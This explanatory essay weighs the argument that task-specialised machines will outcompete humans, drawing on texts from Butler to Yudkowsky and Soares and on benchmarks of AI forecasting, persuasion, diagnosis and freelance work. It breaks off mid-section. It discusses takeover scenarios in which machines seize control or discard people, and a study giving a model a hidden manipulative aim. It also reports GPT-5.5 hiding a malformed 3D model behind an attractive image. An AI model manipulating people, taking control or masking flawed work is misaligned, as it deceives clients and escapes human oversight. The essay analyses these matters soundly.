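# The argument that humans will be outcompeted by machines built for each task: strengths and weaknesses

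## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

The argument that machines built for each task will outcompete humans belongs to the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) endangers people. A person can do thousands of things passably, but a purpose-built machine, designed for a single task or a narrow group of tasks, usually does its work better than a person can. If that holds for every task, then anyone choosing between a person and a machine has reason to choose the machine each time, and eventually nobody needs people for anything. Some writers limit their prediction to work. Others also predict that machines that do everything better will decide what happens, and that people will lose their say over the future, or their lives.

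*AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* gives the simplest statement of the argument. It was posted some time between September 2025 and July 2026 on LessWrong, an internet forum whose members have long discussed AI risk. The core passage is five sentences long and begins, "Humans are not optimised for any particular purpose." The writer then says that for any task or behaviour, people can already "build a machine that does it more reliably than a human". The writer takes this to settle the matter, concluding that nobody needs humans, who are "selected against in favour of more reliable machines by any rational designer".

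Those five sentences come late in a much longer post, and the writer bases most of the case for losing control on a definition of "intelligence" instead. The writer traces the word to Latin words for "choose between" and takes it to mean the ability to choose what happens, and to go on choosing it despite obstacles or active opposition. On that meaning, building something more intelligent than all humans is the same as handing it control, and the writer sees no need for further steps. The conclusion follows, but only because of the definition. A machine that welds car doors more reliably than any welder has no ability to choose what happens against opposition, so evidence about welding, or about any list of similar tasks, doesn't show that anyone is building an intelligence in the writer's sense. The writer also claims that a slight but consistent edge in making decisions is enough to win,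 using ratings from a video game as an illustration, and exempts today's language models, which the writer considers fairly harmless.

The post does not rely on two familiar arguments for AI risk. One is "inner misalignment", the worry that training a system towards one goal can leave it pursuing another. The writer dismisses this because an optimiser gives you what you optimised for. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. The writer thinks humans do that every day. The argument rests instead on the superiority of machines at tasks, the definition of intelligence, and the claim that "human flourishing" is such a small target among possible goals that designers will almost surely miss it. The writer holds that almost any other goal in a sufficiently intelligent machine ends in human extinction, and that every goal ends with humans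 out of power.

In *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016), Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, drew a cheerful conclusion from nearly the same observation about tasks. He wrote the guest essay for Scientific American the week Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo finished beating the Go master Lee Se-dol four games to one. He expected machines to replace people in any well-defined task because, when two otherwise equal devices compete to solve a problem, the more streamlined one wins. Any ability the problem doesn't require is overhead, and people are good at "too many things to be the best at any one of them". A handaxe digs up roots better than a bare hand but can't grip a spear, and a hoe digs better still but is poor at cutting wood.

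Littman had another reason, which doesn't depend on streamlining. He wrote that performance improves when the goal stays fixed and more kinds of competitor are allowed. The deepest anyone has swum unaided is 331 feet. Fins, weights and inflatable bags take a diver to 702 feet, and machines have carried people to the bottom of the sea. In chess, he put the best program at about 3,100 on the Elo rating scale and the best person at about 2,900, a gap that would give the program roughly 76% of the wins. Mathematically, adding options to a set can never make the best option in it worse, so the best possible design for a task, out of all designs including the human one, is at least as good as the human. But this doesn't guarantee that the best design beats the human by any margin, or that anyone has found it, and the LessWrong writer's "already" requires both.

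Littman attached two conditions that the LessWrong writer drops. His devices are "otherwise equal", and his prediction covers only goals that someone can specify clearly and precisely. The second condition gave him hope. He argued that human intelligence keeps redefining and extending itself, which changes the rules of the game and the measures of success, so people stay valuable. That works only while people have the power to change those measures, and the LessWrong writer expects them to lose it. Littman did not take this danger seriously. A year earlier, Littman (2015), in *Rise of the Machines*, had called a world where superintelligent machines enslave or destroy humans "purely science fiction". He pointed to the rising cost of making chips, the physical limits on transistors and the existence of problems that computer scientists generally believe no fast program can solve. These are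 reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow without limit, but they are much weaker reasons to doubt that it will pass the human level at particular tasks, and his 2016 essay accepts that it will.

In the third version, a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, decides whether to keep people around. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their September 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. On a page titled *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, they write that "happy, healthy, free people aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". They argue that people would only slow a superintelligence down when it builds a power plant or designs an experiment. They cite chess, where a human paired with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than the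 AI alone, and medicine, where doctors who consult an AI often diagnose worse than the AI does by itself. They answer the objection that human advice might still add variety by arguing that a superintelligence could design a range of minds that is more varied than humanity and takes fewer resources to run. In their view, it would keep people around only if they were the best available means to one of its goals.

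The page belongs to the *Resources for Chapter 5*, where Yudkowsky and Soares address hopes that a superintelligence might benefit humanity despite the problems in the previous chapter. By that point in the book, the AI exists, has its own preferences and makes the decisions. The efficiency argument is about whether an AI that is already in charge has any use for people, so the page doesn't argue that better task performance brings control. The words "happy" and "free" also narrow the claim. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that humans are useful for many things, and a world could contain people who are useful to an AI but are neither happy nor free.

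### Earlier versions

The idea dates back at least to 13 June 1863, when *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, later a novelist, signed "Cellarius". Writing less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He proposed that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He thought watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He also predicted that, as people kept giving machines more power and more ability to regulate themselves, "in the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race".

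Butler reached that conclusion by a different route from the modern argument. The competition he describes is between machines, such as the watch and the clock, and nobody chooses a machine over a person. He thought machines would still need people to feed, repair and above all reproduce them, so he expected humans to live on as horses and dogs do, under kindly masters and probably better off than before. In his account, machines gain "real supremacy" because more people every day spend their lives tending them. His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, and he added that if people found this impossible, it would prove that their servitude had already begun. It is hard to tell how serious he was, because in the same letter he also looks forward to a fertile union between two steam engines. He developed the idea further in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Whether or not he was joking, the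 letter describes a way for control to pass to machines while people are still busy and necessary, which the argument about better machines for each task does not allow for.

A century later, the statistician I. J. Good extended the argument to the designer. In a 1964 paper, discussed in jefftk's *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (2026), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so machines would also beat people at the designer's own job, and the "rational designer" of the LessWrong post could turn out to be a machine. Good treated capability and control as separate questions. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also opened the paper by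 claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

### Terms

These writers variously compare machines with people by how reliable, streamlined, efficient or intelligent they are. A machine or person can rate high on one of these measures and low on another, as three everyday cases show: a lift, an aircraft's autopilot and a manager hired by a shop's owners to run it.

A task is a piece of work with a stated goal and a way to tell whether it has been done. A lift's task is to take passengers to the floor whose button they pressed. Capability is what a system can achieve, at its best or on average. Reliability is how consistently and predictably it does a given task across repetitions and changed conditions. The lift has little capability, since it can only go up and down, but it is reliable because it does this thousands of times between faults. Agency means pursuing aims across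 situations, which includes choosing the means and adapting to obstacles. The lift has no agency, because when its doors jam it stops and doesn't look for another way to get its passengers upstairs.

The autopilot has a little agency, because it makes its own corrections to hold a heading and altitude in shifting winds. But the pilots chose both, and they take over when conditions exceed the autopilot's limits and it disconnects. The pilots have control, which is the power to decide which goals to pursue and to stop or redirect whoever or whatever is pursuing them.

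The shop's manager makes more errors than the lift. She forgets orders and has bad weeks. But when a supplier goes bankrupt she finds another, and when roadworks close the street she has deliveries sent to the back door. This ability to respond to problems is agency, and the owners pay her for it. They also delegate to her, meaning they hand over decisions but formally keep the right to take them back. They still have control on paper because they can dismiss her, but after she has made every important decision for ten years, dismissing her may be harder than they expected.

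A selector is whoever or whatever decides which workers or machines to use, keep or copy. The building's owner was the selector when the lift was installed, the airline when it bought the aircraft, and the shop's owners when they hired the manager. A market or an AI can also be a selector. In these three cases the most reliable performer has the least agency and the least prospect of taking over anything. This shows that reliability is not evidence of agency or a prospect of taking over, or vice versa. It doesn't prove that these qualities never occur together, and a machine might well have both.

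### The argument in six steps

With those terms fixed, the argument looks like this:

1. Humans are not optimised for any particular task.
2. For each task, someone can build a machine that does it more reliably than a human.
3. Together, these machines can replace people.
4. Rational selectors will choose the machines.
5. So machines outcompete people.
6. So machines decide what happens.

None of the four texts contains all six, and where they share a step they often mean different things by it.

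| Step | LessWrong post | Littman | Yudkowsky and Soares | Butler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Humans not optimised for any task | Stated | Stated: people are good at too many things | Unstated | Unstated |
| 2. A more reliable machine for each task | Stated, for any task, as true already | Stated, for well-defined tasks | Stated as efficiency, for almost any problem | Unstated |
| 3. Together they can replace people | Unstated | Unstated | Stated, for a single superintelligence | Rejected for the foreseeable future: machines need attendants |
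| 4. Selectors choose the machines | Stated: "any rational designer" | Implied: the streamlined device wins | Stated: the AI chooses | Only between one machine and another |
| 5. Machines outcompete people | Stated | Only in well-defined tasks | Stated | People become inferior but stay on |
| 6. Machines decide what happens | Stated, mostly from the definition of intelligence | Rejected in his 2015 article | Assumed from the outset | Stated, from growing dependence |

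Step 1, the claim that humans are not optimised for any task, gives a reason to expect machines to outperform humans before anyone has checked task by task, much as Littman's principle about streamlining does. It does not prove that machines are better, since a worker whom nobody designed for a job may still be the best one available. Step 1 is also less important than its position suggests, because if a better machine is available for every task, the outcome is the same whether or not anything shaped humans for one.

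Step 3, the claim that the machines add up to a replacement, is the one the LessWrong writer skips. The post goes directly from "any given task" to "Humans aren't needed". Its next paragraph also changes the subject from a great many machines that people built for separate jobs to "this thing", one advanced AI that does whatever it decides. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a single system from the start, so they don't have to explain how a welding robot, a chess program and a lift would together come to run a hospital.

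Leaving premises out is normal in this debate. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about the risks and effects of AI, along with the reasoning behind each, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated. Speakers nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left out about a third of their causal claims and about two in five of their definitions. The LessWrong post fits this pattern only partly, because it states its definition of intelligence but leaves out a causal claim about how separate machines combine. The models filled in missing premises by assuming that each speaker was coherent, and the six steps above rely on the same assumption about the post. A less charitable reader could treat step 3 as a gap in the argument.

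The argument has a separate gap between winning at tasks and deciding what happens, which becomes clear when its six steps are compared with fuller cases for AI risk. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the standard reasoning in order to look for faults in it. The first premise she lists is that any superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed, and she gives separate reasons for it, including that goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable and that training may produce it unintentionally. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a long introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation, argues separately that AI has no ceiling at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely act on goals, that those goals would very likely be wrong, and that building it with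 wrong goals would be lethal. Of these claims, only the one about the ceiling resembles anything in steps 1 to 5.

Other reconstructions introduce the loss of control at a different step. In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, one of two co-authors of a paper in the philosophy journal *Ratio* summarises their version. Its first premise already states that an artificial superintelligence "would be out of human control", so the loss of control doesn't have to be derived from superior performance. Another premise is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and the conclusion is that such a system might have a goal at odds with human existence. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list of arguments with replies, does include the derivation from performance. The argument there is that people will build or select AI systems to be highly competent,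 and the systems will therefore gain the power to achieve their goals. One reply is that power takes many forms and a lead in competence may not outweigh the rest. Another is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, so anyone who accepts it needs to explain why corporations are not an existential risk too.

Even in that list, the systems already pursue goals before their competence brings them power. The LessWrong writer thinks designers will almost surely fail to give machines the right goals, but that view applies only to machines that have goals, and nothing in the five sentences about tasks implies that machines will have any.

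## In what sense are humans not optimised for any task?

The first step of the argument is that humans are not optimised for any particular task. This is largely true if a "task" is the kind of work an employer would advertise. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more surviving offspring, and it shaped humans in conditions very unlike an office or a car plant. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) write in *The Wisdom of Nature* that for at least 200,000 years people had to hunt and forage, win mates, survive parasites, and fight off predators and rival tribes at close quarters.

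A body that has to cope with many demands is a compromise, because its parts compete for the same food. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. The brain, heart, gut, kidneys and liver together use 70% of the energy the body burns at rest. A bigger brain would have needed more food and made birth more dangerous, since the mother's pelvis limits the size of a baby's head. Other animals face the same pressure. For example, bats that hunt in open air, where finding the way is easy but flying takes a lot of energy, have relatively small brains.

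### Why an evolved design can be improved

Bostrom and Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, were writing about improving people with drugs or genetic changes, and they barely discuss machines. They first ask why, if a change would make people work better, people haven't already evolved to be that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and argue that anyone who can't answer it should suspect a hidden drawback. They offer three kinds of answer.

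Bostrom and Sandberg give several reasons why evolved human traits may not suit people today. One is "changed tradeoffs", which means that evolution's compromises suited an environment that has since disappeared. When food was scarce, a brain that burned more energy was a liability, but many people today would gladly eat more in exchange for more mental energy. Another is "value discordance", which means that people want things other than the largest possible number of descendants. Bostrom and Sandberg compare this to a mediocre technician who could never design a BMW but could convert one into a crude device for collecting rain.

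The remaining answer, "evolutionary restrictions", covers designs that natural selection could not reach. Cells build with proteins in water, so no animal could grow a titanium skeleton or a silicon chip. Selection also gets stuck where every small change makes things worse, even if a large one would help. People would probably be better off without an appendix, but a slightly smaller appendix gets infected more often, so the organ stays. Some useful traits have also not had time to spread.

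These answers support step 1, but they help someone improving a person more than someone building a machine. Changed tradeoffs and value discordance explain how a poor engineer can improve on a brilliant design by starting from the finished product. As Bostrom and Sandberg point out, putting new wheels on a car is much easier than building a car. A machine builder has no finished person to modify and has to start from scratch. The builder does have steel, silicon, mains electricity and the ability to work backwards from a goal, which evolution lacked and which therefore fall under evolutionary restrictions. Even here Bostrom and Sandberg advise caution, because natural selection has often achieved with primitive means what engineers can't do with the best technology. In an updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021), Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe add that expecting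 to beat evolution will become more reasonable as technology advances.

A builder who wants only one job done can avoid this difficulty by leaving out everything that job doesn't need. For collecting rainwater, a bucket works better than a converted BMW and costs almost nothing.

### Generalists and specialists

The bucket is an instance of the streamlining principle in Littman's Scientific American essay. To illustrate the principle, suppose each design gets 100 units of effort, more effort on a task always improves performance on it, and effort on one task does nothing for any other. A generalist that spreads its effort evenly over ten tasks gets 10 units in each. A specialist that puts all 100 into one task beats the generalist at it, and nine other specialists can do the same at the remaining tasks. The specialists win because their effort is concentrated, even if humans are well made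 and engineers are no cleverer than natural selection.

But the ten specialists use 1,000 units in total, so in this version they win because they have ten times the generalist's budget of 100. If they had to share 100 units, each would get 10 and every contest would be a draw. Littman's condition that the competing devices be "otherwise equal" holds in each contest but not for the team as a whole.

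The assumption that tasks have nothing in common is also unrealistic, because eyesight, memory and language help with almost all of them. Suppose the generalist puts 40 of its units into abilities like these, which count in full towards every task, and divides the other 60 equally among the ten tasks. Each task then draws on 46 units, the 40 shared ones and 6 of its own.

| Design | Total cost | Effort that counts in each of the ten tasks | Effort that counts in an eleventh task |
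|---|---|---|---|
| Ten specialists, fully funded | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Ten specialists sharing one budget | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Generalist, nothing shared between tasks | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Generalist with 40 units of shared ability | 100 | 46 | 40 |

A specialist given the full budget still beats this generalist at its own task. But if a team of specialists has to split that budget, the generalist now beats them at every task. The generalist can also make a start on an eleventh task, which none of the specialists can do at all, because it can draw on the shared abilities. A generalist that had only learned ten separate skills couldn't do the eleventh task either.

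If the tasks are fixed, the specialists are the better choice for anyone who can afford them. The owner pays the 1,000 units once and then copies the designs for far less than they cost to produce. Littman's examples, robot arms on a car assembly line and computers that route phone calls, do jobs that stay the same for years. If the tasks keep changing, each new one costs another 100 units and a wait while somebody designs the machine. That may be worthwhile for a task that will come up a million times, but it is unlikely to be for a problem that comes up once, like the shop manager's bankrupt supplier.

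### What people are adapted for

Step 1 is least convincing when the task is learning a new job. Bostrom and colleagues note that evolution selected little for mathematics or literacy specifically, but did select for general learning abilities, which people apply to both. These abilities are the real counterpart of the 40 shared units. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay from early 2025, describes how the brain starts with well under a gigabyte of genetic information and, largely by teaching itself, acquires everything from fine motor skills to trigonometry. The essay also suggests that evolution optimised brains for making simple tools and getting along in complicated groups of people.

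The LessWrong post's claim that humans are not optimised for "any particular purpose" is too strong, because natural selection shaped people to learn unfamiliar work, handle objects and cooperate, all of which employers pay for. Machines could still outperform people at these things, just as a racing car is faster than a cheetah even though selection shaped cheetahs for speed.

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. This is known as Moravec's paradox, and the usual explanation is evolutionary. Selection has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and they feel easy because people are so good at them. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and people find it hard, so the human standard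 that a machine has to beat is lower.

The 2025 essay turns this into a rule that the better suited people are to a task, the longer machines take to catch up. Human evolution did not reward long multiplication, and the processor in a cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Chess suits the brain better because it rewards judgement about patterns. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it needed 480 custom chips and won by only two games to one, with three draws.

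Moravec's paradox is a useful but rough guide to the order in which machines overtake people. It puts perception among the hard problems, but people have already lost their clear lead at recognising objects in photographs, which is a perceptual task. It also doesn't predict when machines will catch up, or set a limit they can't pass. Finding out how far they have come at ordinary work requires measurement.

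### The brain's power use

People are unusually good at thinking on very little energy, an ability that seldom appears on lists of tasks. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses an average of about 97 watts. A fifth of that goes to the brain, or about 20 watts, which is less than many laptops use. Nvidia's H100, a chip that companies have widely used to run AI models since 2022, can draw up to 700 watts, and its successors draw more.

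A task's energy use depends on both power and time, so a 35-fold difference in watts doesn't show that the brain is 35 times more efficient. The brain uses 20 watt-hours in an hour of thinking, which the chip uses in about 103 seconds. A chip that does an hour's human work in one minute therefore uses less energy than the brain, but one that takes ten minutes uses almost six times as much. Counting the whole body, which the brain can't work without, raises the break-even time to between eight and nine minutes. A complete comparison would also include the energy used by cooling and by the other chips a large model needs, plus each user's share of the training energy. On the human side, it would include about twenty years of upbringing.

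The answer therefore varies greatly with the task. The 2025 essay estimates that a phone multiplies two 1,000-digit numbers with the energy in 0.00003 grams of fat. That is about one joule, which the brain uses in less than a tenth of a second. The same calculation would take a person weeks.

The brain's low energy use also explains some of its limits. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) points out that artificial minds need not share the brain's constraints on energy and head size, since a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. A brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours in an eight-hour day, which would cost a few pence as mains electricity. An employer who pays hourly wages would hardly notice that saving and would happily spend a hundred times as much on electricity for better work. This is another example of value discordance, because humans are close to the best at energy efficiency,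 which mattered a great deal on the savannah but matters little to employers.

### How much room is there above human performance?

Whether a better design is possible depends on the task as well as the worker. AI Impacts notes that people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and that they get most of the available value when choosing lunch from a menu. A machine can do these tasks faster or more cheaply, but not much better. At Go, there was plenty of room to improve on the best human players.

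The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much important work is more like noughts and crosses than chess. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that chess is unusual because speed matters so much in it. In many other areas, they think, the world is so unpredictable that trained people already perform about as well as anyone could. Their two testable predictions were that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

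In forecasting, the prediction still stands, but the human lead has almost gone. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from a draw. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by 20.03. Four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, so individuals did a little better than the team result suggests.

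A second test, ForecastBench, gives similar results. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Early in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017 on the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes. By July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems that were no longer distinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. It added that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

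ForecastBench deserves less trust than Metaculus on this point, for two reasons. First, Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human side of the comparison dates from a single exercise in 2024. The firm has a commercial interest in superforecasters, but the institute concedes that its statistical adjustment for the gap grows less reliable with time. Second, forecasters receive the current market price for questions taken from prediction markets. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that none of the forecasters with enough settled questions to test, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price, and that someone who copied it would have looked about as good as the best of them.

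Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts a draw, but we would also see a draw while AI was overtaking humans. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) gives a sense of how fast AI is improving. De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he has since changed his mind. On 20 August 2026, a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament.

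The blogger Scott Alexander puts the odds at about 70 to 30 that AI will go well beyond the best humans at forecasting. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), he considers a 2010 study that suggests a ceiling, since prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports results and 6% for film takings. He replies that leagues design sports to be unpredictable, using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, professionals improve on a naive guess by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the markets' improvement in sports. So skill counts for more in geopolitics, though this doesn't show how much skill is left to gain. Alexander's own estimates, which he calls napkin maths, are modest. Where a good prediction market gives 50% to something that then happens, the best possible AI might have given it between 54% and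 62%.

The theory behind the prediction has done badly on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policy positions in live text conversations, and measured how far they shifted their partners' agreement on a 100-point scale. The people included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 people tested did better than the AI average.

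The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study and practise against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. The AI normally wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage apparently came from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

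Narayanan and Kapoor can still partly defend their prediction. They said it might need to allow for minor human limitations such as limited patience, and slow typing could be another. But a campaign choosing between a canvasser and a chatbot has no reason to make the chatbot type slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor had also argued that speed is irrelevant in most areas, but in persuasion by text it accounted for the whole difference.

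The result is also a problem for the streamlining principle. The debaters had trained for years to win arguments, while their opponents were general-purpose models, such as Claude Opus and Gemini, instructed to rely on information. The people were the specialists in this contest, so they can't have lost because they were "good at too many things".

The prediction was narrower, because it concerned persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues tested action as well as opinion, by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser increased it by about 7 pence. Narayanan and Kapoor had already ruled out this kind of evidence, on the grounds that people often give to charity willingly. The AI's effect on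 opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate 4.5 months after the fundraising experiment.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, came closer to testing self-interest by giving Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden aim in conversations about policy, investments and health. People who talked to it were more likely to stake a small bonus on an investment than people who read one-sided information cards, though it had no clear effect on whether they gave up a bonus for a food supplement. The study did not compare the AI with human persuaders. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues also consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, which makes the prediction hard to test fairly at the stakes that matter. So AI has beaten expert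 humans at changing opinions and raising small donations by text, but neither experiment shows whether it would beat them at talking people into something ruinous.

Forecasting and persuasion looked alike in 2025. Evolution had not specifically prepared anyone for either, yet trained people might have been near the limit at both. AI has so far drawn with humans at one and clearly beaten them at the other, and no one could have predicted from step 1 which would be which. Nor could anyone have predicted from it when a better machine would arrive or how much it would cost. Humans were no better optimised for chess in 1950 than in 1997, but it took those decades, and 480 custom chips, before a machine could beat the world champion in a match. That humans are not optimised for a task shows that a better machine may be possible, but not that anyone has built one or that it is cheap enough to use.

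## Can machines already do any given task more reliably than people?

Step 2 of the argument is that, for each task, someone can build a machine that does it more reliably than a human. The LessWrong writer thinks people can "already" build such machines. The argument depends on the word "already", because a machine that is only possible in principle can't take anyone's job.

The claim also depends on the word "any", so one ordinary task that people still do more reliably would refute it as written. Such tasks are not hard to find. It is more useful to ask how much human work they make up and how fast machines are taking them over.

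### Where machines clearly win

Machines overtook people in arithmetic and chess long ago. Calculators and chess programs follow exact rules and do as well on the ten-thousandth attempt as on the first.

AI has now proved a mathematical conjecture that no person had managed to prove. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. Alpöge guided the approach, but Anthropic's model Claude found the proof and was far ahead of him by the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

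A single proof shows that a system can succeed, but not how often it does. In mathematics this hardly matters, because a computer can check each attempt dependably with little computation and discard the failures. An unreliable system can therefore become reliable through repeated attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of producing a valid proof, 500 attempts have a 99.3% chance of producing at least one.

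A doctor has no such checker. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with access to reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

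This is good evidence for step 2, because Microsoft counted the physicians' errors as well as the machine's. Without the physicians' score, 80% might sound too low for an emergency department. The comparison is limited, though, because a simulated patient doesn't need a physical examination, a generalist faced with a baffling case would normally ask a specialist, and diagnosis is only part of a doctor's job.

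### Paid freelance work

Most paid work has no answer key. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on this kind of work with 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already done for clients. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork and paid them for samples of their past work. The projects cover 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few much bigger projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

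An AI agent, a model that can use software and take a series of actions on its own, receives the client's brief and any accompanying files and must deliver the finished product. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. Each judges whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, and the majority decides. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

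The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of the projects would agree about 95% of the time, because both would fail almost everything. Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every AI deliverable that evaluators had passed, which guards against undeserved passes but not against undeserved failures. Outsiders can't check most of the scores, because 230 of the 240 projects are private so that models can't train on them. The research organisation Epoch AI gives the verdict "Not enough info" in *Remote Labor Index*, an entry in its catalogue of benchmarks.

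In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. Many failures were basic, such as an eight-second video where the client had asked for eight minutes. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. The few successes were mostly sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

By July 2026, the best score was six times higher. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reported 16.1% for Fable 5, the figure the Center first published. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, evaluators had scored only 218 of the projects when the US government restricted access to the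 model. If Fable 5 had failed all the others, it would have scored 14.6%. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, also ranked Fable 5 first in late July, at 15.8%. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the best system available now would probably score higher.

Better models account for only part of the rise. In the first round, agents could spend up to $30 on each project. In July, the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second agent criticised each piece of work and sent it back for revision. These changes are fair in a test of what people can already build, because the budget and the critic are part of the machine, but they make the rise a poor measure of how fast the models themselves are improving.

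Fable 5 succeeds on 15.8% of projects, so a client who gives it a random one gets unacceptable work about five times in six. Someone also has to identify the unacceptable work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched the human evaluators on older models, but it passed far too much work from newer ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 produced a malformed 3D model of a bathroom and included an attractive picture from an image generator that hid the problem. A judge has to open and inspect the 3D file to catch this. So a client can't order 500 attempts and let a computer pick out the good one, as a mathematician can with Lean.

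The index also makes freelancers look more reliable than they are, because it uses the professional's work as the standard, so they score 100% by definition. The researchers began with 550 projects and discarded more than half, partly on quality grounds. Real clients sometimes get late, sloppy or unfinished work, and the index doesn't measure how often. But freelancers would have to fail about 84% of the time for Fable 5 to match them, and it is hard to believe clients would keep paying for that.

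A defender of step 2 could reply that Fable 5 is a general-purpose model, while the argument is about machines built for a single task. One of the projects is to redesign an engagement ring around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs still looked carelessly made. A company might well beat the jeweller by training a system only on rings, but until one does, this is a prediction, and the LessWrong writer's claim was about the present.

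### How long a task can AI finish?

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, relates AI agents' success rates to the length of the tasks they attempt. METR pays skilled professionals to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length. The length at which that chance falls to 50% is the agent's "50% time horizon".

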